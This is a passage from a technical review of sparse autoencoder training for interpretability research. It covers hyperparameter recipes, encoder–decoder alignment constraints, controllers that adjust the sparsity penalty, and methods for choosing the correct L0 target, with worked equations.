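| Increase of $\lambda$ from zero | over the first 5% of training | over all of training |
| Default learning rate | 0.00005 | 0.0002 |
| Decay of the learning rate | over the last 20% | over the last 20% |
| Batch size | 2,048 or 4,096 | 32,768 |
| Further constants in the loss and thresholds | none | tanh scale 4, bandwidth 2, starting threshold 0.1, weight of 0.000003 on a penalty for inactive latents |

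The tanh penalty levels off as a latent grows, so it shrinks strongly active latents less than L1 does. The extra penalty on inactive latents makes them more likely to become active again. These penalties give the newer recipe more constants, but a user who accepts the defaults has no more decisions to make. In both recipes, the learning rate and the number of steps follow scaling laws that Anthropic fits separately, and the defaults replace those laws.

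Both recipes also rescale the activations by a single constant so that their average length is $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of entries in an activation. Anthropic's purpose was to make the same $\lambda$ mean the same thing for models of different sizes. Its own April results show that this worked only in part:

| Where the SAE was trained | L0 at $\lambda = 2$ | L0 at $\lambda = 5$ | L0 at $\lambda = 10$ |
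|---|---|---|---|
| MLP layer of a one-layer model | 99.6 | 38.7 | 20.1 |
| MLP layer of a four-layer model | 264.0 | 69.9 | 26.5 |
| Residual stream of the same four-layer model | 81.6 | 33.2 | 8.7 |

The residual stream is the running total of the layers' outputs, and an MLP layer is one of the components that add to it. At the default $\lambda$ of 5, L0 differs by a factor of two depending on where the SAE is trained, and at the other values by a factor of about three. Anthropic also found that L0 could fall by 30% when it trained twice as long with half as many latents, even though reconstruction error and the L1 penalty changed by less than 1%. A team that copies $\lambda = 5$ therefore doesn't know in advance how sparse its SAE will be.

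Anthropic presents these settings as provisional. It asks readers to treat the updates like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting, and says in both updates that it has not tested every decision separately. In April it described one initial value as "set in an unprincipled way". In January it mentioned values of $\lambda$ "around 10" in one paragraph and recommended 20 in another.

People reuse such numbers anyway. The sample run in the SAELens guide uses the April recipe's $\lambda$, learning rate, penalty warm-up and decay, but runs for 30,000 steps instead of the default 200,000. For JumpReLU, the guide uses Anthropic's tanh scale, bandwidth, starting threshold and inactive-latent penalty, but sets $\lambda$ to 5. Three teams could train with $\lambda$ values of 5, 10 and 20 and each believe they were using Anthropic's JumpReLU recipe.

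### A constraint between encoder and decoder

*Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) aims to reduce dead latents and instability by constraining the SAE's weights. Ordinary training lets a latent's encoder vector $v$ and decoder direction $u$ diverge. Brzozowski and Chung measured the inner product $u \cdot v$ in published SAEs and found two clusters in every type they examined, with many latents near 1 and a substantial share near 0.

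A value of 1 is easy to justify when only one latent is active. Suppose the activation lies along the decoder direction, so $a = cu$ for some positive $c$. Ignoring offsets, the latent takes the value $v \cdot a = c\,(u \cdot v)$, and the decoder returns $c\,(u \cdot v)\,u$. This equals $a$ only if $u \cdot v = 1$. The argument doesn't strictly hold for a real SAE, where several active latents can contribute to the reconstruction.

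To force the value to 1, Brzozowski and Chung train a free vector $z$ in place of the encoder vector and compute $v$ from it by adding a multiple of the decoder direction:

$$v = z + \alpha u$$

Taking the inner product of both sides with $u$ and setting it to 1 gives

$$u \cdot z + \alpha \lVert u\rVert^2 = 1, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \alpha = \frac{1 - u\cdot z}{\lVert u\rVert^2}$$

and therefore

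$$v = z + \frac{1 - u\cdot z}{\lVert u\rVert^2}\,u$$

With $u = (2, 0)$ and $z = (1, 1)$, the inner product $u \cdot z$ is 2 and $\lVert u\rVert^2$ is 4, so $\alpha$ is $-0.25$. The encoder vector is $(1, 1) - 0.25 \times (2, 0) = (0.5,\ 1)$, and its inner product with $u$ is 1. Changing $z$ to $(5, 1)$ gives the same encoder vector, because the formula replaces $z$'s component along $u$. The second entry stays free, so the latent can respond to directions other than the one it writes. This makes the constraint looser than weight tying, an older technique that copies the decoder into the encoder. In Brzozowski and Chung's tests, weight tying also reduced dead latents but made reconstruction worse.

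They trained L1, TopK and BatchTopK SAEs with and without the constraint, on 50 million tokens from the Pile, using the same two models, layers and three widths as SAEBench. Aligned training improved reconstruction for L1 SAEs at all four values of $\lambda$, for every width and both models. It still improved reconstruction on Gemma with 500 million tokens, where it also beat the published SAEBench SAEs. For TopK and BatchTopK SAEs, they report improvements at the less sparse settings.

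The constraint cut dead latents from about 20% in the standard L1 SAEs with 4,000 latents to nearly zero. Combining it with p-annealing, which gradually bends the L1 penalty towards a plain count of active latents, also left almost no dead latents on Pythia. P-annealing alone left about 27% dead, though it was slightly better on loss recovered at the sparsest settings. The 20% baseline deserves some caution because "standard training" covers a wide range. Anthropic reported under 1% dead latents for L1 SAEs with its April recipe, which trains on roughly 800 million tokens by default, although the models and definitions differ.

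To measure seed stability, Brzozowski and Chung trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their seed, matched each latent in one with the most similar decoder direction in the other, and averaged the similarities. On Gemma, with 65,000 latents and $k = 20$, aligned TopK SAEs agreed with each other more than standard ones did, and the difference appeared early in training. They plot the agreement as a curve but don't state its final value. Some of the gain may come from having fewer dead latents, since a latent that dies early keeps a nearly random direction and has no good match in the other SAE. Averaging over only the active latents would separate the two effects.

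Aligned training scored higher on spurious correlation removal (SCR) at every sparsity level on Pythia. On Gemma, standard training scored slightly higher up to an L0 of about 110, and aligned training scored higher above that, by a growing margin. Brzozowski and Chung suggest that alignment helps more when the SAE has to be more selective, but a higher L0 means less selectivity, so the Gemma results appear to contradict their explanation. Standard training also led across more than half of the L0 range that SAEBench recommends, which is 50 to 150. That lead was small, and SCR scores are noisy, so it may be due to chance.

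Brzozowski and Chung call the method "parameter-free", meaning that the constraint adds no setting. They still chose the four values of $\lambda$, the widths, the data, a learning rate of 0.0003 and a warm-up of 5,000 steps for the penalty. Most of the optimisation settings match those SAEBench used for ordinary SAEs, so the recipe probably did not favour the new method.

### Where recipes fail

A constraint or default that works on one model can fail badly on another. Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026), in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, designed an SAE whose latents can be negative as well as positive, so that one latent can cover both "pressure too high" and "pressure too low". They trained it at three places in both Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B. At full width, training collapsed on the residual stream of SmolLM3-3B. In the worst run, $R^2$, the share of variance explained, was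 $-4.3$, far worse than always predicting the average activation. Only 3 of the 24 runs there recovered less than half of the language model's lost performance, so a team that trained a single SAE could easily have missed the problem.

Wieciech and colleagues traced the failure and now recommend smaller starting thresholds and resetting the thresholds of dead latents. This prevents the collapse and improves their published recipe, but they found the fix by examining the failed runs, and the next model may need another. Some researchers do not rely on defaults at all. For vision models, *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a new sweep over learning rate and $\lambda$ for every setting, with six values of one and four of the other.

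Large laboratories use different learning-rate schedules. Stevens points out in *Training SAEs* that Anthropic lowers the rate to zero over the last 20% of training, OpenAI keeps it constant, and Google raises it gradually over the first 1,000 steps. Stevens, who trains SAEs on vision models, uses a fourth schedule. All four evidently produce usable SAEs, which suggests that the schedule may not matter much. But if it is not fixed, researchers could still choose whichever schedule gives them a slightly better score.

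A recipe also tends to favour the method it was developed for. In the June 2024 *Circuits Updates*, Anthropic compared its standard SAEs with TopK SAEs and Gated SAEs (which decide separately whether a latent is active and how strongly). It acknowledged that it had spent less effort optimising the two newer types. It had also let the Gated SAE's decoder directions take any length, as in its April recipe, and the lengths kept shrinking during training until Anthropic changed the auxiliary loss. The newer types still reconstructed activations better, and this conclusion is fairly safe because the bias ran against them. If they had done worse, the comparison would have been little evidence against them.

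The comparison between BatchTopK and JumpReLU is harder to interpret. Bussmann and colleagues trained both with the same learning rate, batch size and 1 billion tokens, and gave JumpReLU a fixed bandwidth of 0.001. BatchTopK reconstructed activations better on both models, but on Gemma, JumpReLU did less damage to the language model's predictions except at the sparsest setting. Decode Research advises at least 2 billion tokens for this version of JumpReLU, so the shared recipe may have suited BatchTopK better.

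Much of the evidence for current defaults also comes from the same few models. *Adam Karvonen's Shortform* recommends BatchTopK as a good default in another popular training library, whose reproducible baselines use the same two models as SAEBench and aligned training. Researchers who compare optimisers have tested default settings across many tasks, but nobody seems to have done this for SAE recipes. Such tests would be cheap on small models. Karvonen puts the cost of training six SAEs with 16,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B, for 200 million tokens, at about $1.20. By contrast, Gao and colleagues did not have enough compute to train their 16-million-latent SAE on GPT-4 to convergence even once.

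## Controllers that adjust the sparsity penalty during training

Because λ controls L0 only indirectly, researchers usually train several L1 or JumpReLU SAEs with different values of λ and keep those whose L0 is close to their target. A controller does this search within a single run. After each batch, it measures L0, then raises λ if L0 is above the target and lowers λ if L0 is below it.

### Why λ does not determine L0

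λ works like a price. Suppose the dictionary's directions have length 1 and lie at right angles to each other, and the penalty is λ for each active latent, as in the original JumpReLU SAE. Switching off a latent with value $z$ then adds $z^2$ to the reconstruction error and saves λ, so the latent is worth keeping only if $z$ is greater than $\sqrt{\lambda}$. L0 is the average number of latents that pass this test:

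$$L_0(\lambda) = \sum_i P\big(z_i > \sqrt{\lambda}\big)$$

How L0 changes with λ depends on the distribution of the values $z_i$, which differs between models and layers. If every active concept has a value between 4 and 5 and the noise stays below 1, any λ from 1 to 16 gives the same L0. Just above 16, L0 starts to fall quickly. Doubling all the values quadruples the λ needed for the same L0.

Nobody can calculate this curve beforehand, because real directions overlap and change during training in response to λ. Even so, *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), which introduced JumpReLU SAEs, showed that training moves each latent's threshold towards the point where an activation right at the threshold improves the reconstruction by exactly λ. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained JumpReLU SAEs on artificial data with a range of λ values and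 found that L0 did not change linearly with λ but tended to stay near the true number of active concepts, as expected if there is a gap between real values and noise.

L0 itself affects reconstruction and interpretability, so a fair comparison of SAE types has to match it. Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained SAEs at many sparsity levels, each on 8 billion tokens, and compared whole curves of reconstruction against L0. For a study with human raters, they picked the SAEs with L0 closest to 20, 75 and 150. Both approaches work, but they require extra runs and match L0 only approximately.

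### The controller in SynthSAEBench

The controller that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built for *SynthSAEBench* leaves the starting λ alone and changes a multiplier $m$, which begins at 1:

$$\lambda_{\text{eff}} = \lambda \cdot m$$

L0 varies from batch to batch, so the controller first smooths it. If $\ell_t$ is the L0 of batch $t$, the smoothed value is

$$\bar\ell_t = 0.99\,\bar\ell_{t-1} + 0.01\,\ell_t$$

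Each batch contributes 1%, and its influence halves about every 69 steps. The controller then estimates how fast the smoothed L0 is rising or falling, and smooths that as well:

$$\dot\ell_t = 0.95\,\dot\ell_{t-1} + 0.05\,(\bar\ell_t - \bar\ell_{t-1})$$

Next comes a test for convergence. With $\ell^*$ as the target, L0 is heading towards it if

$$(\bar\ell_t - \ell^*)\cdot \dot\ell_t < 0$$

This product is negative when L0 is too high and falling, or too low and rising. In either case the controller sets a gain $g$ to 0.01, so that it doesn't overshoot. Otherwise $g$ is 1. The size of the adjustment is

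$$\Delta = 0.0003 \cdot g \cdot \tanh\!\left(10\cdot\frac{|\bar\ell_t - \ell^*|}{\ell^*}\right)$$

The tanh function is close to its input for small inputs and levels off at 1 for large ones, so $\Delta$ can never exceed 0.0003. Finally, the controller updates the multiplier:

$$m_{t+1} = \begin{cases} m_t\,(1+\Delta) & \text{if } \bar\ell_t > \ell^* \\ m_t\,(1-\Delta) & \text{if } \bar\ell_t < \ell^* \end{cases}$$

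It also clamps $m$ to the range from 0.01 to 100. The new value applies to the next batch.

With a target of 25, the controller would respond as follows:

| Smoothed L0 | Direction | tanh term | Gain | Change in λ per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | steady or rising | 1.00 | 1 | +0.03% |
| 40 | falling | 1.00 | 0.01 | +0.0003% |
| 26 | rising | 0.38 | 1 | +0.011% |
| 24 | falling | 0.38 | 1 | −0.011% |

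An L0 that is 20% off target produces 96% of the maximum change. This is an integral controller, because the adjustments accumulate in $m$ and continue until the error is gone. The steps are small so that λ can't change much before the averaged L0 reflects the change. Even at full gain, λ changes by only about 3% in 100 steps, which is roughly the period over which the controller averages L0.

### The starting value of λ

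Small steps also limit how far λ can move. At full gain, a tenfold increase takes

$$\frac{\ln 10}{\ln 1.0003} \approx 7{,}700 \text{ steps}$$

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained each SAE on 200 million samples in batches of 1,024, or about 195,000 steps, so a tenfold correction uses only 4% of the run. At the reduced gain, the whole run could change λ by a factor of only

$$1.000003^{195{,}000} \approx 1.8$$

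The convergence test checks only whether L0 is moving towards the target, not whether it will arrive in time. Suppose λ starts ten times too low, and L0 is falling from 60 towards a target of 25 by one latent every 10,000 steps. L0 would need 350,000 steps to reach the target, but the controller still counts this as convergence and slows its correction by a factor of 100. In practice, random variation between batches would often reverse the sign of such a small measured rate and briefly restore full gain, so a real run should do better than a factor of 1.8. But the correction would then depend partly on batch noise, which is a drawback in a rule meant to make runs comparable.

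The starting λ therefore still needs some care. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso start JumpReLU SAEs with a λ of 1.0 and let the controller act immediately. For L1 SAEs, they increase λ steadily from zero over the first third of training, up to a value that someone has to choose, and only then switch the controller on. Over the remaining 130,000 or so steps, the reduced gain could change λ by a factor of about 1.5.

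The clamp also limits the controller to λ values within a factor of 100 of the starting value. For example, the six λ values that Bussmann and colleagues used for JumpReLU ranged from 0.0008 to 0.02. If a team started from 1.0 in that setup, the controller could not go below 0.01, so it could not reach five of the six values. Reaching the sixth, 0.02, would require a fiftyfold reduction, or about 13,000 steps at full gain. Until then the penalty would be too strong, which is worse than too weak because an L0 that falls too low early in training can do lasting damage.

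### Seven constants in place of one

The controller has seven rule constants:

| Constant | Value | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothing factor for L0 | 0.99 | Averages over roughly 100 steps |
| Smoothing factor for the rate of change | 0.95 | Averages over roughly 20 steps |
| Integral gain | 0.0003 | Sets the largest change in λ per step |
| Reduced gain | 0.01 | Slows the changes while L0 approaches the target |
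| Gain scale | 10 | Sets how far off L0 must be for a nearly full-sized change |
| Lower clamp limit | 0.01 | Sets the lowest λ, relative to the start |
| Upper clamp limit | 100 | Sets the highest λ, relative to the start |

These are in addition to the JumpReLU settings that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso adjusted by hand: a starting threshold of 1.0, a bandwidth of 1.0 and an initial norm of 0.5 for the latents. Rajamanoharan and colleagues had set both the threshold and the bandwidth to 0.001, and reported that their defaults transferred "quite reliably" between models and layers once they had rescaled the activations to a length of about 1. The artificial activations have an average length of 28. If Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained on them without rescaling, scale accounts for a factor of 28 in the thousandfold difference between the settings, and a factor of about 36 remains unexplained.

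The controller replaces one tuned number with seven, plus a starting value, but comparing the counts is misleading because the numbers have different effects. Doubling a fixed λ changes L0 directly, whereas doubling the integral gain makes the controller faster and perhaps less steady but does not change its target L0. A fixed λ also needs a new search for each target, SAE type and model, while Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give one set of constants for both L1 and JumpReLU SAEs at every target. They apparently kept those constants when they changed the artificial data, including the length of the activations, the correlations between concepts and how often each concept occurs. This is fairly good evidence that the constants do not need retuning within this benchmark, but weak evidence about language models, where activations have different scales and training runs have different lengths.

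Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, used a simpler controller that Glen Taggart had shared, with a single constant. At each step it raises the L1 penalty by 0.1% if L0 is above the target and otherwise lowers it by 0.1%. It doesn't smooth L0, test for convergence or limit the penalty. A tenfold change takes about 2,300 steps, less than a third as many as the *SynthSAEBench* controller needs. Karvonen found it "effective and stable", but used it for an easier task, briefly fine-tuning finished SAEs with a different loss after L0 had drifted slightly from its starting value. An SAE that starts from random weights may well need the smoothing and damping, because its L0 changes rapidly.

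Nobody seems to have compared the two controllers on the same SAEs. A team could also test whether the constants affect the finished dictionary as well as the final L0. It would halve and double the integral gain, then check whether the resulting SAEs differ by more than SAEs trained with different seeds.

### Five SAE types at equal sparsity

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared L1, JumpReLU, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit SAEs at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five seeds for each. Matching Pursuit sets L0 through $k$ but has no ordinary encoder. It picks the dictionary direction that best fits the activation, subtracts that direction's contribution, and repeats the process on what remains, for $k$ steps in total.

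The artificial activations had 768 entries and were sums of 16,384 known directions, of which 34 were active on average. Each SAE had 4,096 latents, so none could represent every direction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the SAEs too small on purpose, because they believe the same is true of every SAE trained on a language model. They measured three things:

- Explained variance measures how well the SAE rebuilds the activations.
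- The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each dictionary direction with a different true direction and averages how closely the pairs align.
- The F1 score treats each latent as a detector for its closest true concept, and penalises both false alarms and misses.

Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and F1 scores, with F1 peaking at about 0.88, but reconstructed activations poorly. Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed activations best, but their MCC and F1 scores were poor. JumpReLU and BatchTopK were close on all three measures, with almost identical F1 scores at an L0 of 20 and 25. For most types, the spread over five seeds was too small to see on the plots, so these differences are unlikely to be due to chance.

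The near-tie between JumpReLU and BatchTopK depends on the controller more than any other result does. In these SAEs, a higher L0 led to fewer misses but more false alarms. If the JumpReLU SAEs had averaged a few more or fewer active latents than the BatchTopK ones, that alone would have given the two types a different mix of misses and false alarms. Even at equal final sparsity, their training differs, because BatchTopK keeps its target L0 throughout while a controlled SAE spends part of its training at some other L0.

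Reconstruction error is a poor basis for ranking SAEs, even at equal L0. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso) compared two SAEs at an L0 of 5 on artificial data with 50 concepts, of which 11 were active on average. The trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, while one built by hand from the true directions had an error of 4.88. The trained SAE did better because it blended concepts that tend to occur together, so ranking by reconstruction would have rejected the correct dictionary.

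Matching Pursuit seems to have a related flaw. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso represented the 16,384 directions of *SynthSAEBench* in fewer dimensions, so that the directions overlapped more, Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed activations better, but their MCC and F1 scores fell. The other SAE types reconstructed activations less well. So although the controller lets researchers compare SAEs at equal L0 with little compute, they still have to choose which metric to compare them on.

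The general pattern mostly held when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the artificial data in other ways. But surprisingly, plain L1 SAEs had the best MCC when the strength of each concept varied a lot from one activation to the next. The researchers are not sure why.

### Other ways to adapt sparsity

A target L0 can also go directly into the loss. Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried this by replacing the usual JumpReLU penalty with

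$$\lambda\left(\frac{L_0}{L_0^{\text{target}}} - 1\right)^2$$

They set λ to 1 and trained SAEs on one layer of Gemma 2 9B. The final L0 values were close to their targets, and reconstruction at a given L0 was about as good as with the ordinary penalty. This is simpler than a controller, since it has no memory and only one constant, but it leaves a small error. The derivative of the penalty with respect to average L0 acts as the effective sparsity coefficient:

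$$\lambda_{\text{eff}} = \frac{2\lambda}{L_0^{\text{target}}}\left(\frac{L_0}{L_0^{\text{target}}} - 1\right)$$

The penalty $\lambda(L_0/\text{target} - 1)^2$ has zero slope at the target, so it doesn't hold L0 down there, and L0 settles slightly higher. For example, if the target is 50 and the layer needs a coefficient of 0.004 to stay near that level, L0 settles at 55 with λ = 1, because the slope there is $2 \times 0.1 / 50 = 0.004$. With λ = 10, it settles at about 50.5. A controller that accumulates its adjustments doesn't have this error.

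The finished SAE could also depend on whether the penalty is applied to each input's L0 or to the average L0. Rajamanoharan and colleagues apply it to each input. Averaged over inputs, their penalty includes an extra term, the variance of L0 between inputs divided by the square of the target, which discourages the SAE from using many latents on one input and few on another. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) uses a similar penalty but averages L0 before squaring, which removes that pressure. Its method fine-tunes a new SAE from an existing one and sets the target as a fraction of the old SAE's L0, so the new SAE's sparsity depends partly on what the old one's maker chose.

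The controller in *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026) is closer to that of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso. It averages a measure of sparsity over a window of steps, moves λ up or down, and keeps λ between two limits. But it measures the sum of the latents, not how many are active. For example, the codes (4, 0, 0) and (2, 1, 1) both sum to 4, but the first has one active latent and the second has three. Two SAEs that hit the same target can therefore have different L0 values, so the controller is less suitable for comparing SAE types.

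The best evidence on how such rules behave comes from a different problem, training networks in which most weights are zero. Aloradi, Roith and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Regularization for Sparsity Control in Bregman-Based Optimizers*, worked with two related training methods, LinBreg and AdaBreg, which need values of λ up to 400 times apart to reach the same sparsity. Every 50 steps, their rule multiplies or divides λ by

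$$1 + \alpha\,|s^* - s|$$

where $s$ is the share of weights that are zero, $s^*$ is the target and $\alpha$ sets the speed. If 80% of the weights are zero and the target is 90%, λ grows by 10% when $\alpha$ is 1. Close to the target, the rule makes its adjustments smaller and less frequent.

On two speaker-recognition networks, the controller reliably reached sparsity targets from 75% to 99%, but it needed some tuning. Aloradi and colleagues started λ at 0.01 for LinBreg and 1.0 for AdaBreg, and reduced $\alpha$ from 1 to 0.25 for AdaBreg on one of the networks. On that network, with a target of 95%, sparsity still swung by more than the 1% they allowed. In a variant of the method, λ reached its safety limit of 1,000 and the network never reached the two highest targets. They have not proved that the swings die out, which they name as the main limitation of their work.

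They also found, to their surprise, that networks trained with the rule usually performed better than those trained with a carefully chosen fixed λ, although the two groups did not have exactly the same sparsity. If this holds for SAEs, the path that λ takes during training affects the result, and a controller is useful for more than finding λ. Researchers could test this by training a second SAE with λ fixed at the final value from a controlled run and comparing the two dictionaries.

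A controller of this kind still aims at one average L0 for all inputs. Yao, Zhang and Du (2026), in *AdaptiveK*, argue that complex text needs more latents than simple text. They asked GPT-4.1-mini to score passages for complexity from 0 to 10 and trained a linear probe to predict the score from the language model's activations. The SAE then uses the probe's prediction $c$ to set $k$ for each input:

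$$k = 20 + \frac{300}{1 + \exp\!\left[-s\left(\dfrac{c - c_{\min}}{c_{\max} - c_{\min}} - 0.5\right)\right]}$$

where $s$ sets the steepness of the curve. On Gemma-2-2B, $k$ averaged 112 for the simplest fifth of the complexity scale and 275 for the most complex fifth. BatchTopK achieves similar variation from the strength of the latents alone, without a separate judgement of complexity.

Yao and colleagues report better reconstruction than seven other SAE types at similar sparsity, and say their method needs only one training run, without extensive tuning. The method does spare the user a search over $k$, but Yao and colleagues still chose its range (20 to 320), the steepness of the curve, the prompt for scoring complexity and the weights of four extra loss terms. One of those weights also adapts during training, moving between 0.01 and 0.5 depending on whether the probe is improving. The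 average $k$ was about 215 on each of the four models they plot in detail. This average follows from these choices and the mix of texts, so a user who wants an average of 50 would have to change the formula.

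## Choosing the sparsity target automatically

A controller can bring an SAE to an L0 of 25 or 250, but someone has to choose the target. Most papers avoid the choice by training SAEs at several L0 values and plotting reconstruction against sparsity, as if every point on the curve were equally valid. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, ICML 2026) argues that the correct L0 is the number of concepts active in an average input, and that an SAE with a different L0 learns wrong directions. If this is right, a pipeline might be able to measure the target instead of relying on someone to choose it.

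### Why a low L0 rewards mixed latents

Their smallest example has two concepts, whose directions $f_1$ and $f_2$ have length 1 and lie at right angles. The first concept occurs alone in 40% of inputs, both occur together in another 40%, and the remaining 20% contain neither, so an average of 1.2 concepts are active per input. The SAE has two latents, uses the same directions in its encoder and decoder, and may activate only one latent per input.

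Suppose each latent matches one concept. The SAE then makes no error when the first concept occurs alone. When both occur, it has to leave one out, which gives a squared error of 1, so the expected loss is $0.4 \times 1 = 0.4$. Now let the first latent point partly towards the second concept:

$$l_1 = \frac{\alpha f_1 + (1-\alpha) f_2}{\sqrt{\alpha^2 + (1-\alpha)^2}}$$

The expected loss becomes

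$$0.4\cdot\frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{\alpha^2+(1-\alpha)^2} + 0.4\cdot\frac{(1-2\alpha)^2}{\alpha^2+(1-\alpha)^2}$$

The first term is the error from a latent that no longer fits the first concept exactly, and the second is the error when both concepts occur. The loss is 0.4 at the separated solution, $\alpha = 1$. At the mixed solution, $\alpha = 0.6$, it is $0.4 \times 0.308 + 0.4 \times 0.077$, or about 0.154. Training minimises this loss, so it pushes the latent towards the mixed solution.

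The problem is worse than in the example, which keeps the second latent fixed at $f_2$. If that latent can also move, the SAE can learn $f_1$ and $(f_1 + f_2)/\sqrt{2}$, activate exactly one of them whenever any concept is present, and make no error. It then has a latent for the first concept and a latent for the pair, but none for the second concept.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove a version for any number of concepts. If some inputs contain more active concepts than the SAE may use, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error. Let $A$ be the event that latent $i$ is active while concept $j$ is present but left out, and let $m_i$ and $m_j$ be the strengths of the two concepts. Tilting latent $i$ slightly towards concept $j$, by an amount $\varepsilon$, changes the expected loss at the rate

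$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{d\varepsilon}\Big|_{\varepsilon=0} = -2\,P(A)\,\mathbb{E}[m_i m_j \mid A]$$

which is negative, so a small tilt always helps.

The proof assumes an SAE without offsets and predicts mixing between any concepts that occur together, but the trained SAEs mixed only correlated concepts. In data with five concepts, of which two were active on average, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso set L0 to 1.8 and varied how strongly one concept correlated with the other four. A positive correlation put some of that concept into the other latents, a negative correlation put in a negative amount, and zero correlation caused no mixing. The offsets probably explain the difference from the proof, since they can make up for the average contribution of a missing concept. Concepts in real text do correlate, so offsets are unlikely to prevent mixing there. An L0 only 10% too low was enough to cause mixing,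 and below 1.7 the latents barely resembled the true concepts.

### What reconstruction error selects

The same incentive explains why the SAE trained with an L0 of 5 on the artificial data with 50 concepts reconstructed activations better than the true dictionary. The most common concept occurred in 34.5% of inputs and the rarest in 5%. With an L0 of 11, the true average number of concepts per input, the SAE learned every concept correctly. With an L0 of 5, no latent was fully correct, and those for common concepts were the worst. With an L0 of 18, the SAE mixed some concepts but still learned many correctly. At an L0 of 1 or 2, the trained SAEs explained more than twice as much variance as the true dictionary, although their latents barely resembled the true concepts.

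If L0 is too low, a pipeline that keeps the candidate with the lowest reconstruction error will systematically select mixed dictionaries. A larger tuning budget doesn't help and may do harm, because a more thorough search finds mixtures with lower error. Matching L0 therefore makes a comparison between SAE types only partly fair, since at too low an L0 the winner may be the type that exploits correlations best.

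If L0 is too high, reconstruction error is less misleading but also less informative. *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a similar experiment with 20 concepts, about five of which were active at a time. At an L0 of 8, most of the latents were wrong. The post suggests that with too many active latents, several different dictionaries can reconstruct the activations perfectly, so training doesn't favor the right one. Reconstruction error can't be used to choose L0 either, because it generally falls as more latents become active.

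### The route to the target

An SAE's L0 earlier in training also matters. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained two SAEs on the 50-concept data, both with the correct final L0 of 11. One started at 20 and the other at 2, and each moved steadily to 11 over the first 25,000 steps and stayed there for the last 5,000. The SAE that started at 20 learned the true concepts, but the one that started at 2 still had many wrong latents at the end.

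They think the mixed latents form a local minimum. While L0 is low, training rewards mixing, and once the latents have mixed, small adjustments don't separate them. An L0 that is too high doesn't similarly reward any particular wrong solution, so the SAE can recover. The final phase lasted only five thousand steps, and a longer one might repair more of the damage.

Two runs can therefore use the same data, width and final L0 and still produce different dictionaries. A controller such as the one in *SynthSAEBench* approaches its target from above if $\lambda$ starts too low and from below if $\lambda$ starts too high, and which of the two happened can't be determined from the final L0. An automated pipeline should start with a weak penalty, bring L0 down slowly, and save the whole L0 curve with the finished SAE. Recipes that raise $\lambda$ from zero, like Anthropic's, already approach from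 above. A TopK SAE with a fixed $k$ avoids the issue, but if $k$ is too low, it stays too low for the entire run.

### Detecting mixed latents without labels

Nobody has a list of the true concepts in a language model, so a pipeline needs some other sign that L0 is wrong. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use the average similarity between dictionary directions. For an SAE with $h$ latents and directions $d_1, \dots, d_h$, they compute

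$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{1}{\binom{h}{2}}\sum_{i<j}\left|\cos(d_i, d_j)\right|$$

Mixing makes latents more alike. If a common concept leaks into two otherwise perpendicular latents with weights $\gamma_i$ and $\gamma_j$, the cosine between them rises from 0 to $\gamma_i\gamma_j$. For example, weights of 0.3 and 0.4 give a cosine of 0.12. The correct L0 should therefore be the one with the lowest $c_{\text{dec}}$.

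This works well on artificial data. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso represented the 50 concepts in 40 dimensions, so that their directions had to overlap, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was still lowest at roughly the true L0. When they trained SAEs with only 25 latents, the minimum moved to about 7.6, which is the average number active among the 25 most common concepts. A narrower SAE therefore needs a lower L0, and a pipeline that changes the width has to find the target again.

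An earlier version of the paper used a different measure, computed by projecting a batch of activations onto every dictionary direction, sorting the results and taking the value at a chosen rank $n$. This value should be small in a good dictionary, because most latents are unrelated to a given input. The measure found the right L0 on artificial data, but someone had to choose $n$, and $c_{\text{dec}}$ has no such setting.

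A weakness of $c_{\text{dec}}$ is that it relies on the assumption that the true directions are perpendicular or overlap only at random. If a language model represents Monday and Tuesday with similar directions, a correct dictionary should contain two similar latents, but their similarity raises $c_{\text{dec}}$. Without knowing the true concepts, it is hard to say whether this moves the minimum in practice.

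### Estimates for language models

The most detailed test used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK SAEs with about 32,000 latents at L0s from 10 to 250 in steps of 10, and at wider intervals up to 2,500. Each SAE was trained on 500 million tokens. The earlier, rank-based measure was lowest at an L0 of about 200 to 250 for every $n$ they plotted. As a separate check, they ran over 100 sparse probing tasks, and probes with one latent and with 16 latents both did best in the same L0 range.

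The agreement is encouraging because the probing tasks use labels and the measure doesn't. It doesn't prove that 200 to 250 is correct, since an SAE can be good for probing without finding the model's own concepts. The later version of the paper applies $c_{\text{dec}}$ to Gemma-2-2b and to a second model, Llama-3.2-1b. The minima on language models are broad, and the curve is especially flat just above the best value. The measure can therefore rule out an L0 much too low, but it gives a range rather than an exact target.

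The range for Gemma is also well above the 50 to 150 that Karvonen and colleagues suggested as a compromise between SAEBench's metrics. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso were instead looking for the true concepts. A pipeline's author would have to decide which goal the SAE should serve.

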